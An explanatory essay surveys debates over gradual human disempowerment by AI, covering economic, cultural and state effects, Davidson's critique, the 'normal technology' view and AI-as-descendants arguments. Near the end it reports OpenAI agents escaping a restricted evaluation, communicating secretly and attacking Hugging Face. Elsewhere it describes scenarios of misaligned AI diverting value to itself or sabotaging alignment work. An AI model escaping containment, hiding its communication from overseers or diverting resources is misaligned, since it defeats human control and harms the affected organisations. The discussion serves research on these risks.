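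Elections could continue in such a state, but citizens would have much less influence over what the government did. Politicians would still vote on laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues use this scenario to explain how citizens could lose influence even though voting does not depend on having a job. The scenario is plausible, but the oil states are weak evidence for it because few of them had well-established democracies to lose.

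Duvenaud adds that governments might come to see their citizens as a danger. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and lived on state payments, political campaigning would be their only way to get more money. He thinks a state could not tolerate that many people with time to block roads, and that any party in power would have to restrict protest to keep up with rival countries. Wiblin is not convinced that competition between countries would be strong enough to force such restrictions on a government whose citizens still had money and wanted to keep their rights.

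Theorists also disagree about whether competition between states would reduce spending on citizens' welfare. At a conference that Duvenaud helped organise in summer 2025, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits how much they can spend on welfare. Another participant presented a game theory model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on it, and neither gains by stopping. These models show what could happen under their assumptions, but nobody knows which assumptions would hold in a world of AI-run states.

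### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat these as competing to spread, which until now has always required human minds. This has put a rough limit on how harmful a belief or practice can become, because one that ruins the people who adopt it tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected both violence and sex and did not last.

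AI could remove this limit in stages. At first, people use AI to write songs and stories because it is cheap and can tailor each one to its listener. AI systems also choose what people see, and some people come to prefer endlessly patient AI companions to human friends. Later, AI systems would exchange ideas mostly with each other and learn from each other's output. An idea could then spread because it is easy for AI systems to process and repeat, even if it does people no good. It could also survive after harming the people who believe it, because its spread would no longer depend on them.

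A pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. An early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1. This is not evidence that people have lost control of culture, since Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small and that companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the character.

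The speed of change is a separate danger. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to see how social media could be addictive. If AI systems invented and tested new kinds of propaganda every day, people might not have time to learn to resist one before the next arrived. Personal AI systems that faithfully obeyed their owners would not necessarily help. Duvenaud points out that makers of online videos already know clickbait wastes viewers' time, but those who make something better get fewer views. Obedient AI systems would therefore help them make better clickbait.

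Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let their artists make more elaborate work and reach larger audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal within the countries where they live. Tom Davidson, who has also written about AI and power, objects that AI systems will keep making culture for humans as long as humans have money to spend on it. Duvenaud largely accepts this, but says that human audiences might become a niche in a much larger machine culture. On this view, cultural disempowerment would mostly follow from economic disempowerment, and the income example above would apply to audiences too.

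In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, but brought it back because so many users had formed close relationships with it. Duvenaud sees this as an early sign that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources. He agrees that it was not disempowerment, because people asked for something and got it.

Douglas and Duvenaud have since contributed to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use AI in their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation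 in a thousand.

The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, choose the emojis, and say how many hours to wait before sending it. They appeared to send these messages almost unchanged and then came back for the next one. A few later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Losing a skill did not in itself count as disempowerment, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants.

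Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies that train AI systems on user approval may therefore encourage the problem. Among conversations with user feedback, these seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of users who send feedback may have changed over that time.

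The study is good evidence that some people let AI make very personal decisions for them. It is much weaker evidence for the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because someone who sends AI-written love letters still has a job, a vote and money. Sharma and colleagues connect the study to that argument by reasoning. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If those people let AI make the value judgments, the economy and culture could move away from human values while humans still seemed to be doing the work.

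### How a loss in one domain spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one part of society correct another can spread harm just as easily. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and the public's view of smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to weaken regulation, which would increase their profits and let them replace more workers.

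A policy that protects people from one effect of AI can reduce their influence in another way. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay every citizen an income. This would solve the most urgent economic problem, because families could buy food again, but they would depend for money on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. If it later restricted protest, they would have less to bargain with, and it could threaten to cut their payments. Similarly, a government that protected people from AI propaganda by deciding what AI systems may say would gain great power over what its citizens believe.

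People have also used political influence to restrain economic power. Scientists, campaigners and voters eventually won tobacco taxes and advertising bans against the wishes of a rich industry. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses of human influence can spread from one part of society to another, but not that they would spread faster than people could repair them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. It also describes a scenario in which AI systems run society and people never challenge them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to object, but think they would struggle to do so effectively. Laws could require human oversight or stop AI systems from owning assets, but the more these laws cost, the more companies would gain by evading them. A country that adopted them alone might also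 fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard these limits mainly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

People might also lose the ability to object. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes a chain in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose their skills through lack of practice, and find it increasingly hard to resist. The furniture maker's directors went through the same process, and by year fifteen they could not tell whether closing the workshop was a mistake.

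Nobody has a good measure of how far this loss of influence has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and the share of popular culture they produce. Turan and others are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud says the main difficulty is defining what it means for a group of people to want something and working out what would have happened if they had wanted something else.

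### Duvenaud's hopes and his odds

Duvenaud most hopes that people will have AI advisers that are loyal to them and good at forecasting. Such advisers could warn voters that a law would reduce their influence, and help them organise against it. He sees two ways this could fail. People can all see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate to prevent it, as can happen when countries drift towards a world war. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal AI systems. A government could take the controls that stop AI from helping terrorists build bombs, which nearly everyone supports, and use them to stop AI from helping people organise an effective protest.

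He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if some people are still alive. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, since he thinks people will most likely lose some influence gradually before an AI system or a small group takes over quickly. It is a personal judgment, and he describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences.

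The estimate also depends heavily on what he considers a good future. If he thought that a world of competing, flourishing non-human beings was valuable in itself, he would put the chance of doom at only 5% to 10%. His disagreement with someone who welcomes AI successors is therefore mostly about values, and the two could agree on nearly everything that will happen.

Some of those who welcome such successors point to moral progress. If people a thousand years ago had permanently fixed their values, we would now consider that a disaster, so our successors might be right to think the same if we fixed ours. Duvenaud calls this progress an illusion. We judge past societies by how close their values were to ours, so history seems to improve as it approaches the present. By the same standard, the future will look worse to us as its values move further from ours. Wiblin replied that this does not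 follow if there are moral truths that people gradually discover, as they do in science. Duvenaud answered that even if such truths exist, successors shaped by competition would care about growth rather than morality. His answer assumes that competition will shape AI systems' values more than human training does.

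## The view that handing over decisions need not mean losing control

People can let someone else make nearly all their decisions and still get what they want, if that person serves them well. Tom Davidson applies this idea to AI in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that humans may do almost none of the work and make almost none of the decisions, but he doubts that competition would leave all humans powerless if their AI systems were aligned.

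### Who receives the income when wages vanish

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence when they stop earning wages. Davidson replies that the income must go to someone, and by default it goes to whoever owns the machines, land and companies. Those owners are human, so the human share of income would stay the same, though far fewer people might receive it. The owners would not need to be good at investing, because AI systems could invest for them, much as venture capital funds do for their clients today.

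The income table in the previous section assumed that AI systems could hold income that belonged to no human. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to give them such income. A shipping company can gain an advantage over its competitors by letting AI set every route and price, but its shareholders gain none by giving the AI their profits. A company that humans own can use AI just as freely as one that owns itself. People might still grant AI systems property rights out of sympathy.

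Even if AI systems could earn wages, they might not keep much. Suppose an AI bookkeeper costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Anyone with spare computers gains by running another copy, and the extra copies push the wage down to about $1. The economist Thomas Malthus thought population growth would do the same to human wages, but copying software is much faster than raising children. The bookkeepers would have almost nothing left to save, while people would still collect income from their capital.

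Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In year thirty of the earlier example, people received 243 and AI systems 2,620. A 50% tax that year would raise human income to 1,553, or 54% of the total. Because a later government could cut these payments, Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give every citizen some capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. A government would still have to be willing to set this up, and to do so before citizens lost their influence over it.

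### Audiences and leaders

Davidson expects audiences with money to keep their influence over culture. He admits that AI can exploit psychological weaknesses, and says TikTok already does. But he expects social pressure to counteract this, because people who fall for such products will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who choose better. He also thinks an ideology that favoured human extinction would struggle to attract a paying audience.

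This works best when the harm is easy to see. Anyone can notice that a neighbour spends all day on his phone, but a slow shift in everyone's opinions is much harder to notice because there is no one unaffected to compare with.

Davidson agrees that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he does not see how this would also disempower the people in charge, and asks how exactly it would happen to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading countries and companies. With aligned AI, each could have an assistant that truthfully warned them where their policies were leading.

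These leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. When the dilemma repeats, each side can punish the other for cheating, so cooperation can last. Davidson thinks leaders could probably cooperate in this way, especially with AI to help them negotiate. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and afterwards take control of whatever those systems had gained.

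### When refusing to hand over would be a mistake

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned system could do better on all counts. He compares keeping humans in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Cotra's young heir had reason to fear his manager because he could not tell a saint from a schemer, but if he somehow knew that he had hired a saint, he would be foolish to keep overruling her.

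Davidson says that handing over decisions could increase people's "effective control", meaning that they would get more of what they want. The furniture maker's directors in year fifteen could have had this kind of control and still had no remedy if their system changed. Davidson argues for handing over decisions only when people have very good evidence that a system is aligned and will stay so, and his argument is strongest in that case. People need much better evidence if they can't take control back later.

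### Why Davidson expects a few people to keep power

Davidson concludes that the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

Power could become concentrated without a coup if owners and officials let markets run while everyone else lost their wages and then their bargaining power. For a nurse who has lost both, it may matter little whether a few hundred people or none are in charge. Davidson's conclusion is therefore much less reassuring about her control of the future than about humanity's.

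He also thinks that universal disempowerment requires an unusual kind of AI, too well aligned to seek power but not well aligned enough to serve people properly, and that it would have to stay that way for years. In that time, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans. If the systems were fairly well aligned, they would improve their successors, which would do the work even better. If they sabotaged the work, the result would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Davidson admits that the middle state might persist, for example because nobody can specify what people would want after careful thought.

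A gradual process also gives people time to respond. A coup or an AI takeover might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it, so Davidson would work on those dangers now and leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until people understand it better. This makes sense only if people keep the ability to act while they wait. The furniture maker's directors also had years to respond, but they lost the skills they needed during that time.

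### What ownership is worth to people who cannot enforce it

In *Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit complains that specialists tend to assume someone else's field will solve the problem, so it keeps being passed from one field to another. For example, an economist may say that governments will share out the income from AI, while a political scientist may trust voters to make governments do this. Someone who studies culture may assume that those voters will have enough money and good information to know what they want.

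In Davidson's argument, human income depends on a state that protects property and collects taxes, human influence over culture depends on that income, and human influence over the state depends partly on wealth. He asked in reply why the economy, culture and the state would not keep each other healthy, given that they start out reasonably healthy. Mutual dependence alone does not settle whether they would. Kulveit has the stronger point if AI makes people less necessary to all three at once, because then none is in a good position to help the others recover.

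The dispute is also about whom an aligned AI system would obey. In a rough response under Davidson's essay, Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials merely approving what it prepares. An AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee their loss of power and change the system's goals. He also asks why an AI serving the state would not pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people.

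Kulveit doubts that formal rights keep their force when others do the work. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but he now has almost no say in either. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose this power quietly, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. That is a good objection about how the change began, but the tax authority still shows that money can be collected in someone's name for centuries after he has lost control of it.

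The same could happen to shareholders. Suppose a retired teacher owns shares in a company that AI systems run. Her shares entitle her to a vote and a part of any profit the company pays out. If the company reports a loss, she cannot tell whether it is real. She can ask her own AI adviser, sue, or sell, but the adviser relies on the company's records, the court relies on AI accountants, and the buyers are AI funds. The value of her ownership therefore depends on all of them being honest. Davidson would say that they will be if alignment is solved, but that requires aligned auditors, courts and brokers as well as an aligned adviser for the teacher.

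Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, with or without an AI adviser. Losing savings also does more harm to people without wages, who, like pensioners, cannot earn the money back and may starve. Other commenters replied that investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules give AI no advantage. Davidson saw the rules as another reason to expect wealth to concentrate among the few people who can invest. The exchange supports his prediction on this point, but it also makes capital ownership look like a poor safeguard for everyone else.

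Kulveit also rejects the idea that audiences stay in charge because they have the money. He argues that culture shapes what audiences want. For example, he says that anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that make culture, which Kulveit's example does not account for.

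One commenter was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked aristocratic privilege, partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce, so even if people who favour human control paid for only 1% of the content, theirs might be about as entertaining as the rest, and human readers might prefer it.

One of the paper's authors took up Davidson's question about Trump and Xi. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI system then does as it pleases with his domain. Each leader who accepts gains an edge and puts pressure on the rest. This is the best reply to Davidson's point about truthful advisers, because the leader is not deceived. It also raises the problem that rivals who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, even if they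 deal with each other repeatedly.

### The case Davidson makes against himself

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he rejects. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' systems for customers. The systems do not seek power, but they are misaligned and spend some of what they produce on their own aims. Businesses that tolerate this outgrow those that don't. Their owners come to hold beliefs that excuse it, such as that AI systems deserve a share or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to themselves.

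In this story, hundreds of people could stop the process, and none of them expects to die from it. Rival countries cannot make a binding agreement. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would have to inspect that AI's code and training data for hidden loyalties. The other country refuses because it cannot be sure the inspector will keep its secrets.

Davidson then drops the assumption of misalignment. In this scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but do not sell it, because customers prefer flattery and a truthful system would make the companies look bad. The companies deceive themselves too, so eventually even their executives have no adviser to warn them. A minority with good advice might keep its share of the world's wealth. But if that share is below 1% and people vote on how to use the resources of space, the minority is outvoted.

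He found this second version more convincing than he had expected, though still not a major threat. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and a company's own employees would want honest tools. He also doubts that beliefs could change so much, because radical cultural change often comes only after an older generation dies, and here that generation would still be alive. This differs from ordinary succession but offers only limited protection, since living people can change their views too. American opinion on same-sex marriage, for example, changed faster than deaths and births can explain, because many people changed their minds.

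### AI as a normal technology

Davidson assumes that AI could do nearly all human work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed the world, but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt.

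After a laboratory invents a method, someone must build a useful product from it, and then people must change how they work. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and retrained their staff. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures illustrate the lag, but they predate today's AI agents and may not reflect present use.

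Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and worried managers to keep AI out of high-risk decisions until they can catch such errors.

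Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who checks every decision will usually become a rubber stamp or lose to a less careful competitor, as the bank's reviewer did. They therefore propose other controls. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves strangely. Engineers can give it access only to what its task requires, or install automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI in these ways and specifying what it should do.

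They expect businesses to want well-controlled AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive errors. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. This example suits their argument because car crashes are easy to see. A company would be much less likely to lose ground to competitors over hidden errors, such as the bank's wrongly refused loans.

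Unlike Davidson, who would let AI hold great power if it were aligned, they put little trust in alignment and want to keep AI from getting that much power. If they are right, the furniture maker can stay in year six for decades. But they do not claim that AI will stop improving after the period they describe, and they say they do not know what follows. They also leave out military AI, although rivalry between armies is one of the strongest pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

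Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could count against their view if they prove wrong. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. But few universities would allow an experiment in which AI talked volunteers into serious harm.

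### How these views fare in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the essay's economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. In August, in an essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence fits their view, but it does not count against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect that wages could rise for a while before they collapse.

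Thompson was more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against these threats, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks, but admit that Washington has done little of this. That admission is awkward for their case for human control, which relies on institutions adapting in time.

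They also worry that a government trying instead to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands would need ever more authority over what companies may release. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an early sign of such control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses the related danger that presidents will decide alone how their administrations use AI, and proposes that Congress approve certain high-risk uses beforehand. Both concerns fit Davidson's prediction that power is more likely to end up with a few people than with none, though neither is evidence that this has already happened.

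In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They announce a nonprofit, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society. They also want evidence on how far AI might speed up its own development. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's role in AI research was more likely to grow gradually than suddenly.

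The hardest test for their ideas about control came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment during an internal security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how the agents communicated secretly through message boards. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. That reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI accidents are an engineering problem. But one of the controls they recommend is restricting what a system can reach, and that control failed at a leading AI company. The secrecy is also a problem for Davidson's view, in which leaders need AI systems to report honestly on what is happening.

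80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* acknowledges that incidents of this kind have not yet done significant damage, but warns that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It also describes a quick reaction. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, members of Congress asked questions, two other AI companies disclosed incidents, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to ban superintelligence.

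Much of what outsiders learned depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Over six days, the company gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI research groups, access to information about the attack, and they wrote a 91-page report. The newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish that much detail. European law requires some reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could still go unreported. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposes a huge blind spot in AI policy.

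The episode gives some support to Davidson's expectation that people will respond to problems as they appear. But Hugging Face had a break-in to report, and went to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, whereas a gradual loss of influence might never produce an event to report.

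## The view that AI systems would succeed us as our children do

Some writers expect AI systems to take over from humanity as children take over from their parents. Children eventually run the farms, courts and parliaments for their own purposes, and parents rarely ask them to keep serving the older generation. On this view, people have no more reason to prevent AI systems from taking over than to stop their grandchildren from growing up. Davidson, by contrast, would let AI systems make nearly every decision, provided that they keep serving people.

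### Moravec and Minsky

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observes that people inherit both genes and a growing body of cultural information, which they keep in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work each year. Moravec predicts that machines will eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Our DNA "will find itself out of a job", he writes, because culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. He calls this a genetic takeover.

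In 1988 Moravec thought machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but he expected them to become as complex as humans within a century. Butler had worried about the point at which machines could reproduce without people. Moravec describes that point as a kind of coming of age, but he also writes that the human race will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

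Moravec wants to preserve what people learn, so he can call this something other than oblivion. He complains that much of what a person learned dies with them, while their genes usually survive in relatives. Machines would carry on that knowledge, but this is little comfort to someone who cares mainly about the people themselves.

In a review for The New Yorker, *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser (1989) observed that Moravec was in effect asking readers to redraw the tree of life from the roots. Moravec also gave a more practical reason in a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions. He said that evolution fitted people for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but they now live among millions of strangers and do work that is about as unnatural to them as circus tricks are to animals. People could change themselves, he said, or build robot children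 to suit the new conditions.

He qualifies this view in his later book *Robot*. In a passage that the bookseller AbeBooks quotes, he says that intelligent machines which "share our goals and values" can be viewed as children of our minds. If a machine must share our values to count as a mind child, we cannot know that AI systems will qualify until we know what they will value.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky adopted Moravec's phrase six years after *Mind Children*, in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). The essay begins with the limits of human bodies and brains. Medicine has helped more people reach old age, but the longest lives still end at around 115. Memory experiments suggest that people store at most about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

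Minsky proposes replacing our organs as they wear out, and eventually every region of the brain. The new brains might think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem as long as a year. Since people would be turning themselves into machines, he sees little sense in speaking of "us" and "them".

Minsky treats two different relationships as one. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece may still be the same person at the end, in which case nobody has succeeded her. A machine that engineers build in a laboratory is someone or something else, however much it learned from her. Companies make today's AI systems by training them on text and other data, and no human being has turned into one. These systems might still be our children in some sense, but his reason for dropping the distinction between "us" and "them" does not apply to them.

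Minsky also asked several audiences how they would feel about living for five hundred years. At least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think lives were already too long. Some said old people have to die because the young are needed to weed out worn-out ideas. Minsky, who wanted successors who think better, replied that this would not help much if humans are close to their intellectual limits, since every new generation would face the same limits.

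He asks how many mind children there should be, what they should know and "who should decide their attributes", but does not answer these questions. He ends by predicting that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children".

### Hanson replaces "AI" with "descendants"

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who did AI research from 1984 to 1993, used the family comparison as an argument in a short reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The chapter appeared in the anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. A later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, reprints Hanson's reply in full.

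Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that machines may one day surpass people in manufacturing, scientific discovery, charisma and strategy. People could not negotiate with such machines, because the machines could produce better versions of anything people offered. Unless designers program an AI to preserve what humans value, it may incidentally destroy both those things and humans.

Hanson quotes this warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI", and "we" in place of "humans", and thinks the change loses nothing important. It makes little difference to him whether the descendants are "machines or biological meat", or whether their power comes from intelligence or physical strength. In his view, older people have reason to worry whenever their successors have more capacity and different values. He says parents have always known this and have tried to pass their values on to their children,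 "with modest success".

Part of Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about AI systems also fits the furniture maker's founder, now in his eighties, and his daughter's generation. They can do every job in the firm better than he can, including making tables, finding timber and planning. Nobody has programmed them to preserve his first workshop, and they may well demolish it to build a car park. But Muehlhauser and Salamon also warn that AI systems might destroy humans simply for being in the way. Few people would expect his daughter to do that to him, so the two cases differ on the point that worries Muehlhauser and Salamon most.

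A reworded warning can also describe a danger that is still possible but much less likely. "This tiger may be hungry, and it could kill you" still makes sense with "animal" in place of "tiger", but the danger is much smaller if the animal is a hamster. Hanson shows that human descendants could in principle do what Muehlhauser and Salamon fear from AI, but changing the noun can't show whether they are about as likely to do it. One commenter under the reprinted reply points out that human successors have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

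### How much changes in one lifetime

Hanson bases his reply on three long-run trends. Human capacity has grown, which at first allowed a larger population and lately also higher incomes. That growth has sped up, mostly in a few large jumps such as the arrival of farming and industry. Values have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity did. Since people live at least as long as they used to, they now see more change in a lifetime, and so share more of their lives with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

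Hanson (1998) had earlier quantified the first two trends in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 or 909 years among farmers, depending on the model. In the simpler of his two models, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. With the farming figure rounded to 1,000 years, a person with fifty years of adult life would see the following growth.

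| Economy | Doubling time | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.015% |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 3.5% |
| Industry | 15 years | about tenfold |

A farmer who turned twenty in 1250 would have seen output grow by 3.5% by the time he was seventy. He could teach his grandchildren nearly everything they needed to know, because they ploughed much as he had. Someone who turned twenty in an economy that doubles every fifteen years would see it grow tenfold by the time she was seventy, and much of what she learned when young would be out of date. On Hanson's account, she has more reason than the farmer to find her grandchildren's values strange.

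The fifteen-year doubling time overstates growth in recent decades. It requires growth of about 4.7% a year, but the world economy has lately grown by about 3%. At that rate, output multiplies by a little more than four in fifty years, which is still far more change than the farmer saw.

Hanson then asks whether growth could jump again. In the model he prefers, the next economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The same model gives 1976 and 1996 as sample dates for the jump, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. In another version, he says more cautiously that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a faster economy within a century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast in which he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

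The data on long-run economic growth can't support precise conclusions. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who has modelled this growth himself, says the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may tell us no more than a verbal argument. Even so, farming economies clearly grew much more slowly than industrial ones, since no plausible correction would make medieval output double every fifteen years. But the prediction of another jump in the growth rate rests on only two or three earlier jumps.

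The trend in values is harder to check, because there is no unit for measuring how much values change. Big changes have also happened without much economic growth. The Roman emperor Diocletian began persecuting Christians in 303, and by 380, within one long lifetime, Theodosius had made Christianity the official religion. Growth may make such changes more common, but it is clearly not the only cause.

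In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson concludes that the future "was never going to be aligned", even without AI. He expects economic and technological change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If an economy that doubles every fifteen years sped up fiftyfold, it would grow tenfold in one year instead of fifty years. He argues that human descendants in such a world would soon have cultures very different from ours, and that many of us would live to see those cultures and dislike them.

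This argument is weaker if AI causes the speed-up. Hanson compares a future with AI successors to a future with human successors, but assumes the economy changes equally fast in both. If only AI can make an economy double every few months, a world without it would change more slowly, and its older generations would have more time to adapt. People who fear AI could then accept all of Hanson's claims about rapid change and treat them as another reason to delay AI.

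Hanson's critics most fear a sudden takeover, in which one AI rapidly improves itself and conquers everyone. He acknowledges that such an AI would be less likely than a whole society of successors to respect the property of "obsolete humans", but he thinks this scenario is implausible. In the slower future he expects, older minds might retire and live off their investments, though he says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

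### Cultural genes and people in space

Hanson presented the argument to a wider public in August 2023, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. For billions of years most of these were in DNA, but he says that in humans most have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AI systems to live and work among people, so they give the systems tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy. AI systems that help to build better ones will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that AI systems are "literally our descendants", as long as they inherit such tendencies.

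He then argues that evolution gave people an instinct to fear strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, and another to favour their own descendants, however different. He thinks people now fear AI as a rival, although advanced AI does not exist yet and will come from them when it does.

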